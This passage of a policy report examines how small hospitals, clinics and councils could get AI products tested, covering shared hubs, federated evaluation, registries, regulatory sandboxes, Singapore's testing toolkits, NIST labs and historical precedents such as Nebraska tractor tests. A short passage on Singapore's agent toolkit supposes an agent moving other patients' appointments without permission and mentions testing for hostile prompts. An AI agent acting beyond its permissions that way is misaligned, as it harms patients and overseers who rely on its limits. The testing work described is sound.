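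None of these accounts gives an error rate, the number of labelled cases or the cost of a local test. An independent evaluation was under way in October 2025, but no findings appear to have been published since. DIHI (2026), a report from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, describes the practice network and a technical assistance programme as established, which is progress but not evidence that either works. The pilot will also reveal little about critical access hospitals, because its only hospital site, WakeMed, is a health system in the Raleigh area with hundreds of beds.

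The model also requires a lot from the spokes. Gulamali and colleagues recommend that each have a core team covering project management, IT, analytics, clinical leadership and executive sponsorship. Outside firms or hubs can fill some of these roles, but a clinic with none of them filled would need more than monthly sessions. Five sites are a very small start, since the United States has about 1,500 community health centres and 6,200 hospitals.

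The partnership has been working with the SCAN Foundation and the California Health Care Foundation on a second programme, for safety-net providers in California. CHAI and the national association of community health centres have planned guides, training and a certification programme for vendors. According to Fierce Healthcare, CHAI also wanted to validate models for these clinics through its assurance resource providers. CHAI has since ended that certification scheme, so the guides and training look more likely to last than the validation.

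### The precedent of the Regional Extension Centers

The case for public money rests largely on how the United States introduced electronic health records. The federal government paid for help on a large scale, through the Regional Extension Centers. Even so, leaders of the California Health Care Foundation said that the transition was fragmented and left safety-net providers with different systems from richer ones, and that the mistakes have been expensive to fix (CHCF, 2025).

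*Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (American Institutes for Research, 2016) describes how, from 2010, the US government funded 60 local organisations to help small practices, community health centres, rural clinics and critical access hospitals choose a record system, reorganise their work around it and train staff. The programme cost more than $700 million. Each centre received $500,000 to $750,000 a year for the first two years, plus up to $5,000 for every provider it helped, paid in stages as the provider enrolled, adopted a record system and met the federal standard for using it. Doctors who met the standard could receive up to $44,000 from Medicare or $63,750 from Medicaid.

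The centres reached many of the organisations that now struggle with AI. ONC's *Percent of REC Enrolled Providers in an Organization/Site and Area Type Live* (2016) reports that the centres were working with over 80% of critical access hospitals.

Supporters of AI hubs cite a survey of primary care doctors in which 89% of those who joined a support centre adopted electronic health records, compared with 58% of those who didn't join. These rates cover the 950 doctors who had not adopted records before 2010 or before joining a centre. The researchers adjusted for differences such as the type of practice and its share of Medicaid patients, but doctors who were keener to adopt records may still have been more likely to join.

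An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose keen doctors adopt records 95% of the time and reluctant ones 50% of the time, whether or not the centres help them. If 87% of participants and 18% of the others were keen, adoption would be 89% among participants and 58% among the rest.

The two groups appear to have differed in ways the centres did not cause. Among all the doctors surveyed, 35% of participants had obtained their record system in 2009 or earlier, compared with 21% of non-participants. The centres cannot have caused that difference because they did not exist until 2010. The analysis behind the 89% and 58% figures excludes these early adopters, but it still includes doctors who stayed away from the centres because they did not want electronic records.

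The researchers tried two other methods to address this problem. They matched participants more closely with similar non-participants, and they used the presence of teaching doctors and teaching hospitals in a county to predict who would take part. Participants were still much more likely to adopt records. The second method can remove self-selection only if teaching doctors affected adoption solely through the centres, but they may also have encouraged their colleagues directly. The centres probably helped, but the 31-point gap is a poor estimate of how much.

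The evaluation also found that doctors from practices with the same record system met to solve problems together, which let the centres reach more providers with fewer staff. Clinics that use the same AI product could do this too. However, only 22 of the centres had secured funding to continue after their grants, and their staff mostly thought that providers could not or would not pay. Experienced advisers left for large hospitals and vendors. An AI model needs monitoring for as long as it is in use, so a support centre that closes after four years would leave clinics without help they still need.

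A government that copied the centres could also change its payment terms so that it pays a centre when a clinic completes a local check, even if the clinic then rejects the product. Otherwise the centre would earn more by getting clinics to install AI than by helping them test it. Gulamali and colleagues want such programmes judged by safe and effective use rather than by adoption.

### Federated evaluation

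Hospitals that want to pool evidence often cannot share patient records because of privacy law or their own policies. Federated evaluation sends the model to the data instead. MedPerf, an open-source platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, uses this approach.

1. A committee of clinicians and data scientists chooses the medical question, the format of the data, the definition of the labels and the measures of performance.
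2. The committee packages its instructions as containers, which are bundles of software that run in the same way on different computers. One prepares the data and another calculates the scores.
3. The developer puts the model in a container of its own.
4. Each hospital prepares its data with the committee's software, adds the labels and checks the result. It registers a description of the data set with the central server but keeps the records.
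5. The hospital downloads the model and runs it on its own computers. The scoring software compares the model's output with the labels.
6. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to release them. Only the scores go to the server, where the committee can compare sites.

In a 2022 competition to outline brain tumours on scans, the organisers used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. So the method works for many sites at once, at least for hospitals that have the necessary scans, experts and computers.

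Hospitals could gather cases much faster by pooling them. Fifty hospitals that each see 50 sepsis patients a year would together have 2,500, enough to estimate average sensitivity across the network to within 5 points in about five weeks. For a patient group that makes up a tenth of the total, the network would reach the same precision in about a year, while a single hospital would take 49 years. The network could also estimate how much results vary between sites, which partial pooling requires.

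But federated evaluation leaves each hospital with some of the hardest work. The hospital has to extract its records, convert them to the standard format and supply reliable labels. It also has to install the software, and may need a powerful graphics processor for imaging models. Managers have to approve the project, even though the records never leave the hospital. If the product is a language model, a local clinician may have to grade its answers, and the central committee can only supply the grading form.

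A small hospital also has to avoid revealing information about individual patients. If it has two sepsis patients in a particular ethnic group and reports a sensitivity of 50% for that group, anyone who can identify the two patients knows that the model missed one of them. The network can avoid this by withholding each site's results for very small groups and publishing only the figure combined across sites.

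Federated evaluation therefore does more to remove legal obstacles than to supply labour. It would help a small hospital most if a hub prepared the data remotely or if the record supplier built data extraction into its software. Otherwise, the first hospitals to join will probably be those with analysts, and the pooled results will describe those hospitals' patients.

### Registries that pool monitoring results

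Registries collect results from many sites after a product goes into use. The American College of Radiology, a professional body, runs one called Assess-AI for imaging software. Sites contribute the software's findings, the radiologists' reports and details such as scanner type. The registry compares the findings with the reports and lets each site compare itself with others.

Comparing the software's findings with radiologists' reports saves labelling, because radiologists write the reports anyway. But the comparison measures agreement, not accuracy. A radiologist who has seen the software's finding may be influenced by it, and if both miss a bleed, the registry records that they agree.

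A registry is good at finding faults that affect every site. Suppose a software update reduces a product's sensitivity from 80% to 70%, and 50 hospitals each see 50 true cases a year. One hospital would catch about 35 cases instead of 40, which could easily be chance. Together the hospitals would catch 1,750 of 2,500 instead of 2,000, a drop too large to be chance. But if the sensitivity fell at only one hospital, perhaps because it bought a new scanner, the total would drop from 2,000 to 1,995 and nobody would notice. The registry could report that hospital's result separately, but it would still be based on 50 cases.

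Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues for a wider system of this sort. Paragon, a think tank that favours market-based health policy, says that even after reviewing some AI devices before sale, the FDA cannot predict how they will behave later. It wants health systems that use the same device to share summary figures, but not patient records, in an "aggregated outcome data registry". A health-record supplier or data company could run the registry, and software would collect errors, safety events and signs of decline from patient records at each health system. The registry would alert the manufacturer, the health systems and, where appropriate, the FDA.

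Paragon wants to keep costs low because expensive oversight would increase the advantage of rich health systems. It would therefore limit the extra surveillance to devices that could do real harm and whose output can vary for the same input. Some of these devices would be retested regularly on the manufacturer's original test data, and less often if the results stayed stable. Hospitals would not have to assemble or label any data for the retests.

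This testing is cheap because most of it does not measure local performance. Rerunning a device on its original data shows whether the software has changed, but not how it performs on a particular hospital's patients and records. Paragon also allows for additional tests on hospitals' own data. It cites Epic's first sepsis model as a notorious failure, but a risk score can always give the same answer to the same input and still be wrong at a particular hospital. A rule based on whether output varies could miss such a product.

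The registry would do more for small hospitals, which could learn of a failure elsewhere without running a study. It is less clear whether they would contribute data, since the scheme is voluntary. Paragon relies on fear of liability and concern for patients to bring in manufacturers and hospitals, and it lists financial models and incentives as still to be developed. If small hospitals receive alerts but send no data, the comparisons will again be among large hospitals.

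### The Diagnostic AI Consortium

In August 2026, twelve large US health systems that together care for nearly 20 million patients a year formed the Diagnostic AI Consortium. Its members include Northwell Health, Mount Sinai, Cedars-Sinai and Sutter Health. ICT&health's *Twelve US health systems join forces to test diagnostic AI at scale* (2026) reports that the members plan to design AI-supported workflows together and study whether these make diagnosis faster, safer and better. They will follow each case from scan to follow-up care, rather than measure only whether the software spotted an abnormality. They expect to share their first findings in 2027.

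The members also intend to write methods for testing and governing AI that hospitals outside the group could adopt. This is probably the part most useful to small hospitals, because a tested plan for checking software before launch, with forms and definitions included, could save them much of the shared work in the cost example.

The results may be harder to use. Aidoc, a company that sells diagnostic AI and a platform for running it, supplies the consortium's technical infrastructure. ICT&health points out that the consortium's work is not a neutral comparison of competing products, and that its wider value depends on whether the members publish methods and measures that work without Aidoc's software. A hospital that uses another supplier might learn how to organise a test but little about the product it uses.

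Large systems also work differently from small hospitals. Software that moves an urgent head scan to the top of the list can save time at a hospital where 30 scans are waiting and a radiologist is on duty, but it may save none at a hospital that takes four scans a night and sends them to an outside service. The smaller hospital may also have older scanners. Some consortium members do run small hospitals, including Mercy, which has several critical access hospitals. The consortium could study these differences if it reported the small hospitals' results separately, since they would barely affect an average over 20 million patients.

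The Federation of American Scientists' *Rural Proofing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the broader problem as "rural invisibility", the under-representation of rural communities in the data, design, testing and governance of AI. Adding participants to a consortium will not solve this problem if they are all alike. A critical access hospital might learn more from a consortium of 12 large systems and 3 rural hospitals than from one made up of 24 large systems.

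### Local governments and the GovAI Coalition

Councils have less evidence to share than hospitals, but they have organised to share methods and bargaining power. San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and hundreds of public agencies have since joined. The coalition publishes templates for AI policies, supplier contracts and incident response plans. Its AI FactSheet is a form for suppliers to describe a system's purpose, training data, performance and known limitations.

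A town with no AI specialist can send suppliers this form instead of working out what to ask. The coalition also gives suppliers a reason to answer, because many potential customers want the same information and one completed form can serve them all. This incentive is especially useful where no law requires suppliers to disclose the information.

The supplier fills in the form and may have tested the product elsewhere, so the form does not provide a local test. For software that ranks housing applications, neighbouring councils with similar rules could write test cases together and have officers from each council grade them. The councils would then be sharing evidence as well as paperwork, which is harder because they may not want to publish how they decide who gets a home.

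### Does the rural health fund pay for testing?

The largest source of new money is the federal Rural Health Transformation Program, which provides $50 billion over five years. The law that created it lets states spend the money on training and technical assistance to help rural hospitals develop and adopt technology such as AI. The list of permitted uses does not mention evaluating AI. A state could probably count a local test as technical assistance, but the law does not require one.

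The states therefore decide, and there is little evidence yet of what they will choose. Zionts and Tahir report that it is unclear how well the states will track and share the outcomes of the technology they pay for. Federal officials have encouraged ambitious uses. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has spoken of AI nurses for rural patients, and Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid, has spoken of AI avatars that connect people to mental health services. A small clinic would find either much harder to test than a sepsis score.

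Testing one model at each of the roughly 1,350 critical access hospitals, at $31,400 per hospital, would cost about $42 million, or less than a tenth of one percent of the $50 billion fund. Even if coordination doubled that cost, finding enough analysts, and clinicians with time to read the charts, would be harder than finding the money.

States could add the missing condition themselves. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that Kansas require "rural proofing", a check on whether a tool suits rural conditions, before its agencies adopt or expand high-impact AI tools. A state could apply the same idea to its rural health grants by paying for a shared analyst along with the software and releasing the last instalment only after the hospital reports the result of a local check. Hospitals would need to receive the money even if the result was bad, because otherwise few would look hard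 for problems.

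## What can public test facilities and regulator-run labs offer small deployers?

Governments help organisations test AI in four main ways. They give away software and instructions so that deployers can run their own tests. They pay for test sites that lend developers data, computers and experts. Regulators supervise trials in which a company tries out a product and gets advice on the rules. A few government labs run tests themselves and publish the results.

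| Kind of help | Example | Who runs the test | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tools | Singapore's Project Moonshot | The user | The user |
| Public test site | The EU's TEF-Health | The developer, with the site's help | Depends on the contract |
| Supervised trial | The UK's AI Airlock | The developer, with advice from the regulator | The developer and the regulator, which publishes general lessons |
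| Government lab | US face recognition tests | Government scientists | Everyone |

The word "sandbox" can refer to more than one of these. Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* counts 46 regulatory sandboxes, 15 operational ones and 13 hybrids that combine technical testing with regulatory oversight. A small deployer therefore has to ask what a particular sandbox does and whether it admits organisations that only buy AI.

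### Singapore's free tools and private testers

Singapore has one of the most developed sets of free AI testing tools. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a framework for testing predictive AI in 2022 and later extended it to generative AI. IMDA's subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, offers Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing language-model applications. In January 2026, IMDA released a starter kit that explains how to test these applications for invented answers, undesirable content, leaks of private data and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

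A toolkit for testing AI agents followed in October. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that testers use it to check whether an agent's result was right and how the agent reached it. They look at which tools the agent used, what information it opened and whether it kept within its permissions. A clinic that lets an agent book appointments could use these checks to see whether the agent had moved other patients' appointments without permission.

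The tools are free, but using them takes staff time. In 2025, Singapore ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of staff time over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 50 to 100 hours would cost $5,000 to $10,000, close to the $11,500 for one setting in the Stanford audit. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases.

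A free toolkit does not provide test data or experts. Participants struggled to find realistic data, and the testers needed experts to supply correct answers and check automated grades. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

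A toolkit can also test a different setup from the one staff use. Many automated tests send questions to a language model through its API, the connection that programmers use, while staff may use a chat window with its own hidden instructions and web search. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions to ChatGPT by both routes, with and without web search, three times each. Accuracy differed by 2 or 3 percentage points between the routes, but turning on search lowered it by up to 8 points. In some conditions, answers changed between runs for up to 21% of questions. A deployer should therefore test the product through the interface its staff will use, and ask each question more than once.

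The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026, Singapore had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, a total that appears to include the pilot, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Changi General Hospital took part twice, with software that summarises medical reports and a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses. But AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists mostly large or specialised organisations in the pilot, including two banks, the airport operator and a government technology agency.

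The scheme offers little to organisations that only read about it. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a private firm runs the test and the results stay confidential between that firm and the builder or deployer. Participants publish a case study on the application, method and difficulties, but they do not have to publish the scores. Another hospital reading Changi's case study can learn how to test a chatbot for doctors, but may not learn how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose.

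Testing firms may also charge a fee. In 2025, the organisers were working towards paying part of it, with preference for tests conducted in Singapore. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* describes the current process, in which deployers choose a tester through commercial discussions and complete the test and report within three months. In the same document, a participant from the testing firm PRISM Eval complained about the cost and complexity of testing and wanted the technology to reach small businesses.

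Singapore has since begun to accredit testing firms, and named the first five on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, firms pay no fee and must renew after 12 months. Assessors examine their technical skills, track record and finances. Accreditation helps a small deployer avoid an incompetent tester, but it doesn't lower the price of a test. The deployer also remains responsible for any risks the test did not cover, including those from later changes to the product.

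Public bodies can also use *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a free resource that sets out a shared method for testing AI in public services, from rule-based software to agents. A council could use it to plan a test of its housing software, though its housing officers would still have to decide which of the software's rankings were right.

### The EU's test sites

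As well as guidance, the European Union has helped pay for four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which cover health, farming, manufacturing and smart cities and have locations in 16 member states. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)* puts each facility's budget at €40 million to €60 million, half of it from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. The facilities are for technology providers that want to test products in realistic conditions.

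TEF-Health, the test facility for health care, has €60 million for the five years to the end of 2027. The Charité university hospital in Berlin coordinates its more than 50 partners in nine countries. According to the European Commission (2026), the facility offers more than 360 testing and validation services and will continue after 2027. Small and medium-sized companies get a discount or, in some calls, free services. Larger companies pay a rate for each site they use.

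Health Data Hub, the French organisation that provides access to national health data, offered small companies free services in *TEF-Health Call #3* (2026). These included help with permits and contracts, preparation of records, and a secure workspace with computing power for three years. Companies could also ask for a statistical analysis, with code and a written report, within 60 days. The available databases covered emergency care, heart attacks in the Paris region, eye scans and several cancers. A start-up could therefore test a model on data from many more patients than it could reach by itself.

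This call was open only to small or medium-sized companies that had an AI or robotics product of their own and were owned within the EU or its close partner states. A hospital that wanted to check a product it had bought could not apply. Applicants also had to declare that they had received no more than €300,000 in state aid over the previous three years.

The selection rules also favoured the developer's needs over the buyer's. Judges gave up to 30 of 100 points for the product's novelty, medical need and technical soundness, and 15 for involving users and making the product accessible. No criterion specifically rewarded publishing the results or including small hospitals. Another TEF-Health call reserved 15 points for the applicant's budget and financial record, which could count against a young company with a good product.

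The facility's best-documented case concerns Cardio.AI, software that analyses recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A Portuguese institute helped its developer, XOResearch, correct technical documents and faults in its quality management system. The product then received the CE mark, which allows a company to sell a medical device in Europe. This helped the developer and gave hospitals another legally approved product to choose from, but a small hospital cannot learn from it how often the software misses an abnormal heartbeat.

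TEF-Health also helps run a challenge in which hospitals describe their needs and small companies propose products, which gives hospitals some influence over what developers build. The second round was due in October 2026. Subsidising buyers directly would be a much larger change. If a shared local test cost €30,000, TEF-Health's €60 million would pay for 2,000 such tests. The comparison is not quite fair, because fixing a product before sale helps every later customer, but it shows how large the existing programme for developers is.

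### Trials supervised by a regulator

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, originally by August 2026. Access is generally free for small companies. Developers can apply together with deployers, which gives a small hospital or council its best opportunity under the act to take part. When a trial ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the developer did and learned, but can publish it only if the developer agrees.

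Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, opened a sandbox called AI Airlock in 2024. It accepts products that raise questions existing medical device rules do not answer well. The regulator, the developer and health service experts work out what evidence would settle those questions. Taking part does not count as approval or exempt a product from the rules.

The first group included software for chronic lung disease and a system from Newton's Tree that monitors how AI products perform in hospitals after launch. The Newton's Tree project is especially relevant to small deployers because most cannot monitor for drift themselves. But the regulator mainly learns what to require of developers from a trial with a few products. A small hospital benefits later, if the regulator uses what it learned to write rules that require developers to monitor their products at all kinds of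 sites.

Finance has similar trials. FinregE, a compliance software company, says it took part in a sandbox run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority from September 2025 to January 2026, while developing a language model to answer questions about the regulator's handbook. A credit union might eventually buy a better product because of the trial, but it would still have to check that the answers fitted its own permissions and services.

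### Tests that a government lab runs itself

NIST, the US standards agency, has tested face recognition software since 2000. Since 2017, it has accepted algorithms from developers continuously rather than only during occasional competitions. Both the test photographs and the developers' code stay private.

1. The developer packages its algorithm as compiled software that follows NIST's technical specification, so that NIST can run it without seeing the source code.
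2. The developer signs an agreement and sends the encrypted software to NIST, within limits on how often it can submit.
3. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using visa photographs, police mugshots and other images that developers cannot see.
4. NIST publishes the error rates under the developer's name, so anyone can compare products.

Developers pay no fee for testing. They take part because buyers look at the results, and a good ranking helps them sell. A small police force can compare how often products confuse two people or fail to recognise the same person, and can rule out a poor product without collecting any photographs.

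NIST's published results can also show differences between demographic groups that a single accuracy figure hides. For a 2019 report, its scientists tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million images. The rate at which an algorithm wrongly matched two different people often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Some algorithms had much smaller differences than others, so a buyer could use the results to choose one of those.

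Even this test doesn't replace a local one. NIST tests the algorithm, not the buyer's cameras, lighting or staff, and a mugshot is much clearer than a picture from a street camera. The developer may also sell a different version from the one it submitted. The 2019 report advised owners to measure accuracy on their own images, perhaps with help from a testing laboratory.

Face recognition is also unusually easy to test centrally, because the lab can give every algorithm the same photographs and already knows who is in them. A similar test could work for software that reads retinal photographs or head scans. It would work less well for a sepsis model, whose results depend on how each hospital tests patients and keeps records.

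NIST has begun to test broader uses of AI, but that work is at an earlier stage. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST is still working out how to weight its indicators, measure uncertainty and combine different kinds of data. A small deployer cannot yet use this programme the way it could use a face recognition ranking.

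Government bodies can also test AI for their own branches. The US Defense Department and the non-profit Humane Intelligence tested three language models for two uses in military medicine. DefenseScoop reports that they found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, including demographic bias, and that the department was turning the work into a playbook for its other components. A health ministry could do the same for small public hospitals, which would otherwise each have to look for the same faults.

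### What the NIH pilot found missing

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, has examined whether to set up an AI assurance lab. It worked with MITRE, a non-profit that runs federal research centres, and tested assurance methods on real research projects. Other partners included Massachusetts General Hospital, Tuskegee University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

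NIH (2026) reports that researchers lacked clear guidance, standard tools, formal benchmarks and agreed methods for testing and evaluation. Many built their own tools and spent time on expensive resources that were redundant or poorly suited to the task. NIH and MITRE recommended a shared lab, called CORAL, that would develop playbooks, benchmarks and tests by working on real projects.

These researchers had far more technical support than a rural clinic has. If they still had to build their own tools, a clinic can hardly expect to find a test ready for use. But CORAL is a recommendation, and its intended users are biomedical researchers. A small hospital would benefit only if the lab published methods that worked with ordinary hospital records and didn't need a research team to run them.

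### Taking part without control

Even a scheme that admits under-resourced organisations may give them little say over the test. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) explains that people in advanced economies have developed most methods for checking AI, so the methods reflect the risks and values common there. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when African organisations join such work.

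They distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and access to models that the test needs. An organisation can have one without the other. For example, a clinic might write excellent test questions for a chatbot but depend on a developer's free credits to run them.

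The researchers chose 12 evaluation projects from more than 200 sources. The projects were carried out between November 2022 and December 2025, and three researchers judged who controlled each one.

| African authority over design | African authority over infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or partial | None | Two joint tests with Kenya, a medical test of language models, a fetal ultrasound study | None or minimal in the joint tests, not assessed in the others |
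| Full | None | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| Full | Partial | Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Partial |
| Full | Full | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
| Full | None used | A critique of a medical benchmark, a review of AI in universities | Independent analysis, but no models run |

Control over test design alone never gave evaluators more than partial independence. IrokoBench, which tests language models in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of support. Uhura tested OpenAI's models partly with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked for the company. The team published independently, but OpenAI could have withdrawn access.

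Independent work did not have to be expensive. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied how much recorded speech a speech recognition system needs in two African languages. A foundation grant paid for the roughly 20 hours of processing it used on high-end chips. With no dedicated funding, the South African SAfriSenti team used university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers to test software that detects sentiment in tweets. Its dependence on volunteers limited how much it could do.

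The ultrasound study is the closest to a hospital's local test. Researchers in Barcelona tested an image model on scans from 120 patients in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria. After they adapted it using scans from a few local patients, its AUC exceeded 0.98. They used one ordinary graphics card, so the work did not require expensive hardware. But the African hospitals supplied the images and had no documented role in the design or analysis. If the model later changed, they would probably need outside help to repeat the test.

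### Kenya's role in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues also examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a pilot in November 2024. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a proof of concept for international testing. Two more exercises followed in 2025, one on languages and cybersecurity and one on AI agents.

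Kenya was the network's only African member. In the language exercise, its staff graded answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the agent exercise, they also created ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed the framework set by the leading institutes. The reports list Kenyan staff as co-authors but do not mention Kenya running a model itself.

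This division mattered for grading as well as prestige. In the agent exercise, automated graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice bad grades in Kiswahili, but they did not control the graders. The records are not enough to establish that this lack of control caused the errors.

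Free software would solve only part of Kenya's problem. Singapore ran the language exercise on Moonshot, its open-source toolkit, and tested two open-weight models. Kenya could in principle have used the same toolkit and models. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing resources of its own. Dedicated computing might therefore help it more than another toolkit.

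The evidence comes from public documents, so some roles may have gone unrecorded. Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running models in any of the three exercises, and either country may have chosen its role. The 12 projects are not a representative sample, and the three researchers settled their judgements by discussion but did not report how often they had initially disagreed.

The main finding also follows partly from the definitions. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so an organisation without infrastructure can hardly score well. They also consider that a foundation grant gives the evaluator control, while cloud credits give only partial control because the provider could withdraw them mid-project. This distinction is reasonable in the short term, but over ten years a foundation can also end the work by not renewing its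 grant.

A small hospital needs less independence than a national institute. It mainly needs to know whether to use a product, and it may be happy for someone else to own the computers. But it should have a say in what counts as a correct answer, receive the results for its own patients and be able to repeat the test after an update. Adan and colleagues recommend written terms for access and renewal, and a right for participants to publish separately. A public facility could offer small hospitals the same terms without giving each of them a lab.

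### Should regulators run their own labs?

The best reason for a regulator-run lab is that it does not depend on selling tests to the companies it examines. It can define the outcome in advance, test every product the same way and publish bad results as well as good ones. Taxpayers would pay for results that any hospital could use, which would address the free-rider problem.

Some evidence supports outside testing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 model-release reports from developers with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. But only developers could give authoritative information about things like the origin of training data. A regulator with legal powers could demand that information, which a university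 or private tester usually cannot. The comparison covered general-purpose models, so it doesn't show that a government lab's tests would predict performance at a particular clinic.

The cost of a public lab is a weaker objection when many deployers share its results. Suppose a lab cost $10 million a year and tested 50 products in that time, or $200,000 each. If 100 small hospitals used the results for one product, the public cost would be $2,000 per hospital, less than the value of the hours in one Stanford setting. If only five used them, it would be $40,000 per hospital. The lab would therefore have to concentrate on widely used products, and a clinic with an unusual one would get little help.

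Slow testing may be a bigger problem. If a lab took six months to test a product that its developer updated every three months, the published result would describe a version that hospitals no longer used. The lab could rerun a hidden set of cases after each update. A computer can do this quickly for scans, but a study of how nurses respond to alerts would be harder to repeat.

A public lab can also lose its independence. Regulators need experts from the industry and may over time come to see problems as the industry does, which economists call regulatory capture. An agency that approved a device might be reluctant to publish a test showing that the device fails in rural hospitals. Separating the lab from the officials who approve products would reduce this conflict of interest. Publishing the methods and letting outside researchers check a sample of results would make any remaining bias easier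 to detect.

Political reversal is harder to prevent. The US health department's leaders said in October 2025 that taxpayers would not fund assurance labs. Five months later, NIH, part of the same department, recommended its own lab for researchers. The United States also helped lead the international pilot in 2024 but did not take part in the agent exercise in July 2025. A small hospital that relied on a government lab would need the lab's results and methods to stay available if a later government closed it.

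Governments can avoid some of these problems by leaving the tests to private firms. The UK government takes this approach in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. According to the roadmap, Britain's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies and was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, though independent testers make up a relatively small part of it. Competition might make tests faster and cheaper, but if customers pay for tests and keep the reports private, each small deployer still has to buy its own.

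Public money could instead pay for shared test data. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, a grant competition, funds projects costing £500,000 to £750,000 to build datasets for testing AI. A regulator could do the same for software that reads head scans, provided the data included small and remote hospitals. If 20 such hospitals each supplied 50 scans with a confirmed bleed, the regulator's lab could measure a product's average sensitivity there to within about 2.5 percentage points. If the lab published that figure for every product on sale, a hospital with one old scanner could check whether a product worked at similar hospitals before buying it.

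## How did other industries supply tests that small buyers could not afford?

Like a small hospital choosing software, small buyers of other products have been unable to test what they were buying. A farmer could not measure a tractor's power before paying for it, and a family cannot crash-test a car. The table shows five arrangements for supplying such tests.

| Product | Who does the testing | Who pays | Who sees the results |
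|---|---|---|---|
| Tractors sold in Nebraska | The state university or a recognised foreign test station | Manufacturers | Everyone |
| Crop varieties | Universities | Seed companies and public funds | Everyone |
| Cars | A federal agency and an institute funded by insurers | Taxpayers and car insurers | Everyone |
| Prescription drugs | Researchers who review existing studies | State programmes that subscribe | Everyone at first, later mostly subscribers |
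| Clinical laboratory tests | Each laboratory, on samples from an outside body | The laboratory | The laboratory and its regulator |

### Tractors

In 1916 a Nebraska farmer called Wilmot Crozier bought an unreliable tractor that nobody in the state could service. He later won a seat in the state legislature and helped write a law that made testing a condition of sale (Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory, 2020). From July 1919, manufacturers had to submit each model to the state university, which checked the advertised claims and published the results. Manufacturers also had to keep a parts warehouse and a repair facility in Nebraska. *The Nebraska tractor law and rules for official tractor tests* (Chase, Brackett and colleagues, 1919) explained that farmers and dealers could use the figures on power and fuel consumption to choose a machine.

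The first season gives the best evidence that the tests mattered. *Nebraska Tractor Tests* (Sjogren, 1921) reports that manufacturers applied to test 103 tractors, but only 68 appeared. Of those, 39 went through the tests unchanged and 29 needed changes. The makers of the other 35 may have expected to fail, or their tractors may not have been ready.

The laboratory says that the law drove out disreputable manufacturers, and that the lack of a successful test hurt sales even in other states. This is the laboratory's own account, and the Great Depression also closed many tractor makers. A more specific example is noise testing, which the laboratory introduced in 1971 after farmers asked for it in the late 1960s. It reports that manufacturers began competing to make quieter tractors as soon as the results appeared.

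Manufacturers pay for the tests. In 2004 the fee was about $24,000 per tractor, plus shipping and the cost of sending an engineer or two, according to Farm Collector. That year, manufacturers supported an unsuccessful attempt to repeal the law, arguing that truth-in-advertising rules were now enough. They had already begun saving a lot of money in 1986, when Nebraska started accepting tests from foreign stations that followed a common international code. The Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory says that 29 countries now take part and must accept each other's approved reports.

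The law has also become more flexible. *Current tractor model; testing required* (Nebraska Revised Statutes, 2020) makes the testing system mandatory only for models of 100 horsepower or more. Makers of smaller tractors can skip it, but their customers then lose a sales tax exemption. A manufacturer can also get a temporary permit to sell a model before it is tested. If the manufacturer does not deliver the tractor for testing on the agreed date, it must buy back every one it sold under the permit. If the tractor does not meet its specifications, the manufacturer must notify the buyers and fix the fault, and it cannot avoid the notice by changing its advertising.

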